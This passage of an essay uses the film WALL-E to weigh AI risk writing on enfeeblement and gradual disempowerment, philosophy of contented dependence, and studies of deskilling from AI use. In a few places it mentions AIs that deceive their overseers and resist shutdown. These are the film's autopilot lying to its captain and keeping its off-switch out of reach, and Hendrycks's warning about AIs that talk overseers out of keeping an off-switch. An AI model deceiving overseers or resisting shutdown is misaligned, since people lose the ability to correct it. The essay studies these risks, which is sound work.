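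The comparison gets the order of events wrong. In the definition, people lose their know-how and therefore their ability to govern themselves. On the Axiom, Forthright secretly handed command to the autopilots in 2110, when the passengers had been away for only five years and most could presumably still walk and read. They grew helpless only afterward, and their weakness then helped keep the autopilots in command.

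The passengers' recovery also makes the film a poor illustration of an existential risk, though it illustrates enfeeblement well. Hendrycks and Mazeika define an existential risk as one that can permanently curtail humanity's potential. In the film, McCrea goes from never having handled a book to commanding his own ship in about a day, and the credits show his passengers' descendants farming and painting.

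Another part of the paper gives a better reason to treat enfeeblement as serious. The authors write risk, loosely, as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope.

Enfeeblement fits naturally in the last term of this formula, though they don't apply the formula to it. If people became half as able to cope with accidents, every risk they faced would double, including those unrelated to AI. Critch and Krueger's worry about inherited technologies has the same form.

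The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, took the comparison to a much larger audience. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported it. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* (2023) listed four disaster scenarios from the center's website. The last was enfeeblement, in which people become dependent on AI "similar to the scenario portrayed in the film Wall-E".

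This put the film in the same news story as Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and other well-known people in AI, but the statement they had endorsed doesn't mention *WALL-E*. The story also shows why Critch and Krueger were wary. It quotes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had earlier told the BBC that disaster scenarios resembling science fiction were unrealistic and distracted from present harms. He wasn't talking about *WALL-E*, and people could become dependent on machines far less capable than those in most disaster films, but a reader who saw a Pixar film mentioned in an article about extinction might have been inclined to agree with him.

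The Center for AI Safety later regrouped its list of risks under four headings and dropped the reference to the film. It now discusses enfeeblement as part of an "AI race", in which companies automate more and more work because their competitors do.

### Delegating to keep up

Hendrycks made the argument about competition at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which also has the fullest description of the passengers of any of these AI risk papers. He describes people who are "too weak to walk", get all their nutrition from drinks that robots bring them, change the color of their clothes when told of a new style, and live almost entirely in a digital world. He thinks this future may be closer than it seems. He writes that many people can barely get around their own neighborhood without Google Maps, and that two-thirds of respondents in a 2021 survey couldn't spell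 "separate". He gives no earlier figure for comparison, so the survey doesn't show a decline.

His account of why people would delegate is more persuasive. In a story he invents, companies start by giving AI systems routine tasks such as writing emails, and people check the results carefully. When the work needs no corrections for months or years, the companies drop the checks to save money. They also stop giving detailed instructions. A company that used to describe each advertisement now asks for a new campaign based on past successes. To carry out such broad requests, the systems may need access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses to delegate this much is slower and more expensive than its rivals, and loses business to them.

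Hendrycks adds two pressures that make it harder to turn back, complexity and speed. AI systems create new processes that people can't follow without more AI. They may also think much faster than people. He assumes, conservatively in his view, that computer hardware is a million times faster than human neurons. A machine thinking at that speed would get the equivalent of 11 days for every second a person took, so a manager who spent a minute approving a decision would delay it by the equivalent of almost two years. Hardware speed is a crude measure of how fast a machine can think, but even for a machine only a hundred times faster than a person, the delay would be equivalent to an hour and forty minutes.

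Under these conditions, people may hand over decisions they would much rather keep. For example, two rival cruise lines might each choose between keeping a human captain who approves every maneuver and replacing the captain with an autopilot. The table shows one line's yearly profit in millions of dollars, using invented figures.

| | The rival keeps its captain | The rival uses an autopilot |
|---|---|---|
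| Keep the captain | 10 | 4 |
| Use an autopilot | 14 | 8 |

A cruise line earns more with the autopilot whatever its rival does, because it saves on captains and can cut its fares to take the rival's customers. So both lines switch, and each makes 8 instead of 10. Customers get cheaper cruises, but after a generation neither line has anyone who can steer. This can happen even if every manager would have liked to keep the captains.

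Russell hopes that a change in culture could keep people learning, but Hendrycks's argument applies even if nobody is lazy. A cruise line run by disciplined people would still lose its customers if its rivals automated and it did not. The remedies on the Center for AI Safety page are therefore political, and include safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

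The argument assumes that keeping a person involved makes a company less competitive. The center's page supports this with chess, in which teams of a person and a computer used to beat computers alone but arguably no longer have an advantage. Unlike chess, though, some industries have safety regulators. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that drug companies compete fiercely and still do extensive safety testing, because regulators won't approve a drug without it and companies that cut corners face enormous liability. Similarly, a law requiring every cruise ship to carry a working captain would remove the advantage of getting rid of one. The law would have to cover every competitor, which is difficult when they are in different countries.

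### A ship with no competitors

None of this happens on the Axiom. Buy n Large ran every part of life on Earth before the ship left, and there is no market in space. No other ship is trying to take the Axiom's passengers. The captain's world is neither complicated nor fast, and no one would have lost anything if he had spent every afternoon learning to steer.

The film makes recovery look easier than it would be in the world Hendrycks describes. AUTO is a formidable opponent, but McCrea has only one autopilot to switch off, and no rival can then punish him for flying the ship more slowly and less well. In a competitive industry, the first captain to go back to manual control would lose passengers to other ships, so all the captains would have to go back together.

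The film also fits poorly with the view that competition causes enfeeblement, because its passengers became helpless without any. Hendrycks begins his paper with an optimistic story in which one company, OpenMind, invents human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops a rival. Its trustworthy researchers ensure that the product always promotes human flourishing. Buy n Large had much worse managers, but it also dominated its market, and its service robots were just as attentive. Ending competition would remove the pressure to delegate, but people might still be tempted to do so.

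Hendrycks allows for this, since his passage on the film starts with machines that are too helpful and mentions complexity and time pressure only afterward. The film illustrates the first of these causes well but doesn't show the other two.

It's odd that he leaves AUTO out, because elsewhere in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* he warns of AI systems that deceive their overseers and persuade them that an easily accessible off-switch is a needless liability. AUTO lies to its captain, and its switch is too high for anyone in a hoverchair to reach. But his passage on enfeeblement is about harm from machines "doing what we told them to do", which describes the robots that bring the drinks better than it describes AUTO.

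"Too weak to walk" is fair for most of the film, but the passengers walk off the ship at the end. Hendrycks's summary leaves out their recovery and a corporation's secret order that the ship never take them home.

### The textbook version

In 2025, Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety referred to the film in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. After describing how people might slide into dependence, they say that anyone who has seen the film may find that the outcome "somewhat represents" its humans. Their comparison is the most cautious of those made by these writers, and probably the most accurate.

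Much of their description does fit the Axiom. They expect some people to withdraw from friends and family into relationships with AI, which can be satisfying without making demands. On the ship, John and Mary had each spent years beside other people without noticing them. They also expect people who let AI plan their finances and careers to lose the ability to recognize bad advice. When the plant goes missing, McCrea accepts AUTO's false explanation and sends EVE for repairs.

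The film fits Grey and Segerie's argument about institutions less well. They write that as companies and governments automate hiring, lending and medical decisions, individuals lose the people inside those institutions who used to exercise judgment on their behalf. The Axiom's passengers still have one such person in McCrea. His job has shrunk to the morning announcements, but the ship gets home because Buy n Large never abolished it. Grey and Segerie also think that a society might dismantle so much of what it needs to manage without AI that going back becomes practically impossible, whereas the film's happy ending depends on the passengers still being able to go back.

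The way they sort risks helps explain why AUTO so rarely appears. They treat enfeeblement as a systemic risk, one that arises from how a whole society uses AI and can occur even if no particular system behaves badly. An autopilot that locks up the captain would confuse the example. They discuss AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, as AUTO does, in a different part of the chapter, where they don't need to mention the film.

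### Is *WALL-E* the standard image of enfeeblement?

*WALL-E* is arguably the standard film example of people whom machines have looked after too well. A robotics researcher, a pair of textbook authors and the founder of a research center at Berkeley have all used it. Writers on AI risk seem to use other films for other concerns. Hendrycks mentions *Her* when he discusses artificial companions, and Viganò and Sempreboni mention Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, when they wonder whether the machines might turn on people.

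Many of the examples are connected. The 2022 list of hazards, the website that the BBC quoted and the 2023 paper all come from Hendrycks or the organization he directs. Grey and Segerie cite his work in their section on enfeeblement. When Hendrycks wrote the 2022 list, he was at Berkeley, where Russell teaches, and Critch was at Russell's research center there. The film is famous enough that each of them could have thought of the comparison independently, but counting mentions exaggerates how many people did.

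Among these texts, only Ghaffar's paper depends on the film for its argument. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention it in one clause, Viganò and Sempreboni in one question, and Grey and Segerie in one sentence. Their arguments would be unchanged without it.

Some important work on closely related risks does not use the film. Critch and Krueger's entry on enfeeblement is one example. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their labor and thinking. Its abstract explains this through voting and consumer choice and mentions no film. *WALL-E* would be little help there, because nobody on the Axiom votes or has another company to buy from. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes even the pleasant version of this future without the film. In it, benevolent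 AI systems manage and control a society of happy people, which the article says "could look like a utopia".

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" is the obvious alternative to *WALL-E*, and for some purposes a better example, because its machine breaks down and nobody can repair it. Russell used the story before he used the film. The other writers don't mention it where they discuss enfeeblement. It would have suited Hendrycks and Mazeika, whose definition is about lost know-how, but more of their readers will have seen *WALL-E* than read Forster.

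The film is a familiar illustration of enfeeblement in writing on AI safety, and probably the film that writers in the field use most often for this purpose. To establish that it is the standard image, someone would have to count the texts on enfeeblement that use it and those that use something else or nothing. The examples from 2025 also don't show that it has spread much beyond people who already worry about AI risk. Russell described the passengers to a podcast audience that December, and Grey and Segerie were writing for students of AI safety. We can't tell from either example whether AI executives, or critics who doubt the risk, associate the Axiom with dependence on machines.

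## What have the passengers lost, if they are content?

The passengers in *WALL-E* have lost four things, though most writers who use the film as a warning point to only one, usually know-how. The passengers have lost ability, since they can't walk, cook or steer. They have lost power, since nothing they decide affects where the ship goes. They have lost awareness of their situation. Mary didn't know there was a pool, and nobody aboard except AUTO knows that Buy n Large cancelled the trip home. They have also lost purpose, since they have nothing to do that matters to them.

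Captain McCrea has lost less than the passengers in some respects. He has no more power over the ship's course than they do, and doesn't know it, but he looks forward to the morning announcements and notices how empty they are as he makes them. Noticing this probably makes him less content than most people aboard, and more likely to take an interest in a clump of dirt.

### Two invented ships

The passengers on an invented ship, the *Olympia*, run five miles before breakfast, build their own telescopes and could draw the engines from memory, but a sealed autopilot chooses the route without their input. On a second invented ship, the *Assembly*, the passengers can't stand up or do long division, and robots feed them. But every spring they vote on where to go next, and the autopilot takes them there.

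| | Ability | Power over the course | Awareness | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Axiom's passengers | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| McCrea before the plant arrives | Mostly untested | Lost, though he keeps the title | Partial | One small task |
| The people of the *Olympia* | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept by most |
| The people of the *Assembly* | Lost | Kept | Kept | Depends on the person |

People are disempowered when they lose real influence over what happens to them, whether or not they have grown weaker. This has happened to the people of the *Olympia*, who are not enfeebled, while those of the *Assembly* are enfeebled but not disempowered. On Earth, educated people under a dictatorship live rather like the people of the *Olympia*, and a parliament that votes on power stations none of its members could run has something in common with the *Assembly*.

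The separation has a limit. If the people of the *Assembly* forgot what a planet was, the autopilot would have to explain the choices to them, and its wording could decide the vote. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a society might reach that point. Institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time they do, people get worse at judging, until they no longer have the expertise or standing to dispute what the machines decide. They keep their votes and formal authority, much as McCrea keeps the title of captain.

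So control over the ship's course depends much more on awareness than on muscle. Giving an order takes little strength, but a person has to know there is a choice and understand the options.

People can also lose power long before they notice. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) draws on a tradition in which being free means not being subject to another's arbitrary power, whether or not the other uses it, so a slave with an easygoing master is still unfree. By that standard, the passengers lost their freedom in 2110, even though, as far as the film shows, AUTO had no reason to stop anyone from doing anything in 2500. The captain was the first to find out, when he wanted to return to Earth in 2805.

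It isn't obvious which of the two invented ships a sensible person should choose. People on the *Assembly* can vote to open a gym, whereas no vote would give the people on the *Olympia* control of the helm. But the people on the *Olympia* are much more likely to get through the seal.

### Who made the passengers weak?

McCrea seems to blame AUTO. During their argument, he looks up at the portraits of past captains and notices that AUTO is a little closer in each one. The sequence is frightening, but it shows only that AUTO was there. A better test is to remove the possible causes one at a time.

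If Shelby Forthright had never issued directive A113, the Axiom would probably still have spent nearly seven centuries in space, with the same chairs and the same lunches. The ship had to wait for a probe to find a plant, and as far as McCrea knows, none had before EVE. The order kept the ship in space only after EVE came back with one, so AUTO held the passengers back for only about a day.

The secrecy may have done more harm than the ban. If the captain had known in 2110 that the cleanup had failed, he could have told the passengers, who might have prepared for a long voyage or insisted on going back to help while they could still walk. This is speculation, but the secrecy is the most likely way the order weakened anyone.

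If the order had stood but the service had disappeared, leaving the passengers without chairs or drink robots, they would have had to carry things, cook and repair the plumbing. They would still have been trapped in space, but they would have ended up more like the people of the *Olympia*. So the service made the passengers weak. AUTO shares some of the blame because the order gave it control of everything, including the steward robots, and it never used them to get anyone to exercise on the jogging track.

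Buy n Large had sold the passengers a holiday. A week by a pool does most people no harm, and the effects of even five years might have been reversible. The company gave every passenger the chair it had advertised for Grandma and put a screen in front of every face. The ship's computer addresses the passengers as "Axiom shoppers". A business that makes money from requests earns more when people make more of them, and it has little reason to teach customers to manage without it. Seven hundred years later, the robots were still promoting new colors, although nobody was left to collect the money. The passengers could become helpless without anyone at Buy n Large intending it, because the company designed the service for a short stay and nobody redesigned it when the stay became permanent.

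How much the passengers are to blame depends on when they lived. The first generation could walk and chose each day to use the chairs. Their descendants had known nothing else since the nursery, and would have switched off their screens only if they had thought there was something else to look at.

### How people might stop being needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose power without a secret order. They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because these systems needed people to function. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and some consent.

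Machines then become better or cheaper than people at work, decision-making, art and even companionship. Managers and officials come under pressure to use them, and those who refuse lose out to those who don't, much as in Hendrycks's argument about competing companies. As people leave these roles, they have less to withhold if somebody treats them badly.

In a hypothetical country, the government collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. If everybody stopped work for a year, the government would lose at least 70 percent of its income, so it has to keep workers reasonably happy. After automation, it collects $200 billion, nearly all from companies that run on AI and only $4 billion from wages. A year-long strike would now cost it 2 percent of its income. The government could afford to treat its citizens better than ever, but it has much less reason to.

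People might try to use their votes to protect their jobs, or persuade one another to buy from companies that employ humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures to spread from one area to another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Governments may gain new ways to influence what citizens think, making it harder for them to organize.

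None of this requires an AI system to seek power or disobey. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin that it could happen even if researchers solved alignment and every system followed its operator's goals. He put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent. That number is his judgment. The argument describes pressures in one direction, and estimating a probability would also require knowing how strongly people will resist them.

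Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects people to push back a good deal. He complains that in such scenarios feedback always makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows a comparison from the history of weapons, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, so the complaint is a little unfair. But they explain why resistance might fail, whereas Jedlička expects conflict to change the course of events, perhaps differently in different countries.

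He also thinks people's beliefs about AI could matter as much as what it does. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of losing control could similarly set off a revolt against AI well before anyone had lost control. The same mechanism could make people give up. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought gradual disempowerment to a general audience. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, told CBS News that many people feel powerless because solving the problem would take the whole of society. People who feel that way are unlikely to start the revolt Jedlička has in mind.

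### A ship with no use for its passengers

The Axiom fits the end of this story better than the beginning. Its passengers do no work, so they would gain no leverage by striking. They pay no taxes, and nobody asks for their consent. But they didn't get there gradually, since Forthright took the captains' power away with one message.

The biggest difference is that the Axiom's machines keep serving people they don't need. In the invented country, the government could spend the money that goes to citizens on something else, but nothing else aboard the Axiom has a use for the passengers' food. The service robots still have the goals that Buy n Large gave them when it needed customers. AUTO's fixed objective nearly stopped the passengers from returning to Earth, but equally rigid objectives have kept them fed for seven hundred years. If someone had reprogrammed the drink robots, the passengers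 would have had nothing to bargain with.

The forum post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that it is possible but extremely hard for people to accept a future they don't control and plan for it to be a good one, and that the odds are worst for people who lose control by accident. The Axiom's passengers lost control without being told, and they live in comfort because the film's screenwriters chose that outcome.

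### When would the loss be permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as a separate catastrophe from extinction or the collapse of civilization. Humanity would have to lose both its meaningful influence over where civilization is going and every realistic means of regaining it. People could be numerous, healthy and rich when this happened.

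The definition concerns whether people can still challenge important decisions and revise the arrangement, so it excludes a lot of ordinary dependence. People who hand decisions to machines may still be able to overrule the machines, replace them or change the rules. They don't have to supervise every action or understand every part of the system.

Sienicki and Sienicki keep two quantities apart. One, *H*, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much influence people have at a given time. The other is the probability that they avoid losing it for good,

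Q = 1 - P(E | F),

where F is the process that threatens their influence and E is the permanent loss. A low *H* doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. Even a low *Q* is only an estimate made before anyone knows how things will turn out.

The passengers had almost no influence over the Axiom's course for nearly seven centuries, but by this definition their disempowerment was never permanent. AUTO still had its switch, the probes still went out, and the holo-detector still worked. An observer in 2800 would have had trouble telling this ship from one with no way back, such as one where AUTO had sent a robot to weld the switch in place. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each year there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a probe found a plant and the captain cared enough to fight for it. The chance of going 700 years without this happening is 0.999 to the power of 700, or about 50 percent. Seven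 centuries of powerlessness would therefore not be surprising, even though people would almost certainly escape eventually if the odds stayed the same.

### "I want to live"

If the passengers had never gone home and had been content, it would be harder to say what was wrong with that. Permanent powerlessness seems bad when those in charge are cruel or careless, but the Axiom's robots are neither.

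AUTO makes a poor case for staying when it tells McCrea, "On the Axiom you will survive." McCrea would have had trouble answering if AUTO had argued that the passengers are comfortable and rarely complain, and that he wants to put thousands of people who can't walk onto a ruined planet without asking them.

When McCrea answers that he wants to live, he seems to mean that he wants to act on something outside himself, not that he wants to feel better. He has just protested that he can't sit there and do nothing while his home is in trouble, and he is willing to give up a good deal of comfort to help. But he is speaking only for himself. The ship can't go back to Earth without taking the other passengers too, and those who liked their life on board might have wanted a say.

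### Three views of a good life

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of what makes a life go well into hedonism, desire-fulfillment theories and objective-list theories. These theories differ on what the Axiom's contented passengers have lost.

Hedonism about well-being holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Suppose an hour by the pool is worth 2 points of pleasure, so a passenger who spends 16 waking hours there has a day worth 32. A settler on Earth might have four hours worth 5 points each and twelve hours of digging and hunger worth -1 each, for a total of 8. A hedonist who accepts these invented numbers should leave the passengers where they are. But if boredom reduces the value of the pool to less than half a point an hour, the settler has the better day.

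The film makes this question easier by showing the passengers bored. They look as bored during the morning announcements as McCrea does. A hedonist would find it harder to criticize the Axiom if the passengers were cheerful. John Stuart Mill, himself a hedonist, thought that people find happiness only when their minds are on something else, which would explain why passengers are bored on a ship that promises "everything you need to be happy". He also thought that some pleasures were better in kind than others, and that people who had tried both should judge. John and Mary have tried both screens and the pool, and they prefer the pool. But they are only two people on their first evening there, and the pool might also become dull with time.

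Desire-fulfillment theories say that a life goes well when people get what they want. On the simplest version, the passengers are doing very well, since a robot grants nearly every wish in seconds. But many philosophers who hold this view count only the desires that people would have if they knew the relevant facts, and McCrea's desires change as he learns more. He is relieved when the trip home first falls through, but a day later he is ready to fight for it. By then he has seen what Earth actually looks like, so he isn't relying only on attractive pictures of it.

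On an objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Common examples are knowledge, friendship, achievement and control over one's own life. The passengers do badly on all of these, which matches what most viewers feel about them. But it is hard to explain who decides what belongs on the list, and why an item on it is good for a passenger who has thought about it and doesn't care.

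Krook imagines an AI system that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people can. Everyone would then live under something like a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for a person who can't. He argues that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. His main support is the "happy slave" of American slaveholders' propaganda. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

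Douglass's answer refutes the slaveholders because they were wrong about how slaves felt. It shows that people with power are bad judges of other people's contentment, but not that nobody could be content without autonomy. The passengers are a better test of that, because nobody beats them or puts them to work. The conservatorship is a closer comparison, but a court is supposed to find that a person can't manage before it appoints a guardian, whereas Buy n Large took control before the passengers became incapable.

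### The experience machine

Robert Nozick devised the best-known argument against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would think the experiences were real. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered, everyone should plug in, but Nozick expected people to refuse. He thought they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and he wrote that someone in the tank is "an indeterminate blob" with no particular character.

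Pixar's artists arrived at blobs differently from Nozick, and the Axiom isn't really an experience machine. The food is real, and the friend on the screen is a real person in the next chair. The sky is fake, but the passengers could find that out. The main thing they lack is doing things for themselves. Nozick also let his customers out every two years to decide what to experience next. The Axiom's first passengers expected a similar chance after five years, and Forthright took it away without telling them.

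People may refuse to plug in partly because they prefer the life they are used to. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 percent said they would stay connected. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent said they would stay. Far fewer would have chosen to stay if people valued reality above everything else. A passenger who learned the truth about the Axiom would be in a similar position, with a ruined planet as the alternative, so the passengers would probably be divided over whether to leave.

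### Wanting what there is

The passengers' contentment is also suspect because it may rest on adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the limits of their situation. The philosopher Jon Elster's example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who have been poor or mistreated all their lives learn to be pleased with very little, so a survey of their satisfaction would make their situation look acceptable. Stuart Russell's remark that people can adapt to almost anything raises the same worry.

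Unlike Aesop's fox, who saw the grapes he rejected, the passengers have never seen Earth, so they never turned it down. Their wish to stay in their chairs is therefore weak evidence of what they would choose if they could go anywhere.

But anyone who wants to overrule other people can call their preferences adaptive. Strangers often assume that disabled people who say they are happy have merely learned to put up with their lives. Farmers have adapted to their way of life too. If growing up aboard the Axiom discredits the passengers' love of comfort, growing up on Earth might discredit a viewer's belief that hard work is good for people.

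One way to respect the passengers without taking their contentment at face value would be to land the ship, leave the chairs running and let people go in and out for a year. Some would plant vegetables, and others would return to their chairs knowing what they were turning down. The film doesn't show such a trial, and McCrea never offers one.

### In defense of leisure

John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Ireland, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should welcome the end of work. He thinks most jobs are bad for those who do them, because employers have too much power over workers' lives and work takes up too much of their time. The Axiom looks wrong largely because nobody has a job, but on his view that is an improvement.

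Danaher isn't defending the Axiom, though. He worries that machines will cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, leaving people as passive recipients of benefits. His preferred answer is a "virtual utopia" in which people devote themselves to games and other pursuits chosen for their own sake. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Such a game can demand years of practice, and the skill and friendships that come from it are real. By this standard, the passengers' virtual golf was a promising start, but they needed better games and fellow players who would notice if they improved.

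In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his earlier work on the dangers of AI, imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. The changes would go deeper than the loss of paid work. People would not need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and even parents might find that a machine did their job better. Bostrom still finds more that could make life worth living than one might expect: pleasure, rich experiences, activities enjoyed for their own sake, goals people deliberately set themselves, and the ties of tradition and other people's expectations.

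The Axiom provides mild pleasure but almost nothing else on Bostrom's list. Its engineers could have improved it a great deal without sending anyone back to Earth to dig, for example by removing the headrests. McCrea's announcements already had some value of the kind Bostrom describes, since they were a tradition and thousands of people heard them.

Bostrom's question is harder to answer for the film's ending than for life on the ship. McCrea finds his purpose in a planet that needs help, and he teaches the children to water a seedling because they will have to eat. But the robots came back to Earth too, and they could presumably plant the fields faster. Once they learned how, McCrea would be farming by choice, and someone would have to stop the robots from doing it for him.

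## Do people lose abilities when machines do the work, and can they regain them?

Machines have done everything for Captain McCrea all his life, so he can choose to farm only if he can learn how. Nobody has studied people in his position, but researchers have tested what happens when students, programmers and doctors use AI and then have to work without it. The results can look contradictory, partly because the studies measure three different effects.

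Deskilling is the measurable decline of a skill after a tool takes over its exercise. For example, a retired taxi driver may have forgotten streets he once knew after ten years of following directions on a screen. A driver who gets lost when her phone dies halfway through a trip is not deskilled if she can still read a map and just wasn't watching the streets. Nor is her son if he never learned to read a map, because he didn't have the skill to begin with.

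Only the Axiom passengers who left Earth around 2105 had much skill to lose. Those born on the ship never learned much to begin with. Studies of experienced workers are therefore relevant to the first few decades of the voyage, and studies of students and beginners are relevant to the remaining six centuries or so.

### Working without help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a series of randomized trials with 1,222 people. AI improved people's results on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, but soon afterward they did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. Giving up is the more worrying result because people who drop a hard problem miss the practice that would make the next one easier. But people who do badly just after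 the help stops may have lost patience rather than ability.

The best-known study of this kind is much smaller. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays, some with ChatGPT, while sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, reports that the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects lingered when they later wrote unaided.

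Weak brain connectivity during the writing is hard to interpret, because a person whose computer is drafting the essay has less to do, just as a passenger in a hoverchair uses her leg muscles less. It would suggest a loss of ability only if it continued when she had to write alone. The evidence on that comes from a final session with just 18 people, some of whom were switching to ChatGPT instead of giving it up. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment on* the study, argue for a more conservative reading of the results, questioning the small sample and the analysis of the brain recordings, among other things.

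### Failing to learn

In the fall of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment at a large high school in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, and the rest had a version that gave hints but withheld the full solution. Teachers had supplied this version with the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

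In practice, students with only books and notes earned 28 percent of the marks, those with the ordinary chatbot about 42 percent, and those with the hint-giving tutor about 65 percent. On the exam, students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored about 27 percent, compared with 32 percent for those who had practiced without AI, a relative drop of 17 percent. Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI.

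The students' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it that question themselves, it was right only 51 percent of the time. If students had been studying its solutions, its mistakes in reasoning should have appeared in their exam answers, but the researchers found no sign of this. Students seem to have copied the solutions without thinking about them. They also didn't realize they had learned less.

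*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar result for professional programmers. In the study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz afterward, without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15 percent of the marks, although the paper gives the gap as 17 percent). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group was not significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

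The programmers who worked alone made a median of three errors, compared with one in the assisted group, and had to fix them. Shen and Tamkin think this is largely how they learned. Their recordings also show big differences within the assisted group. The four people who handed all the coding to the assistant finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent on the quiz. Seven others, who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose how to work, the better learners may have been more interested in Trio.

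Both experiments measure failure to learn, and both tested people the same day. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period, using ten years of records from mathematics software. The researchers analyzed 3.2 million interactions, according to the summary in *PAUSE*. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and they did worse on them in later supervised tests. Rismanchian told the education think tank FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. The records show what students do outside an experiment, but the researchers couldn't assign students to use or avoid AI, and other things changed in schools over the same decade.

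Other students learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. One group could use any AI tool. On a test taken without AI right afterward, that group averaged 63 percent and the other group 56 percent. The students with AI access were more likely to cheat on this test, which could account for up to about a third of the gap. But a week later they were still 5 points ahead, and they wrote clearer essays without help.

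How people used the tool mattered again. About half of the AI users mainly had it explain things, while about a third had it do the work. Students in the second group handed in better essays on the first day, but the advantage had disappeared a week later. Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. Many of these experiments used AI designed to coach students, so the average is weaker evidence of what happens when students can just ask for the answer.

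The results in Turkey and at the American college may also differ because the students were learning different things. Someone can learn a good deal about gene editing by reading a clear explanation. But solving equations and debugging code take practice, and students learn much less if a machine does that practice for them.

### Losing a skill once held

Concern about deskilling in aviation predates today's chatbots. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, which Bastani and colleagues cite as a precedent. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the plane by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of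 their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed.

The strongest sign of deskilling from AI so far comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. On days without AI in the three months after, that figure was 22.4 percent.

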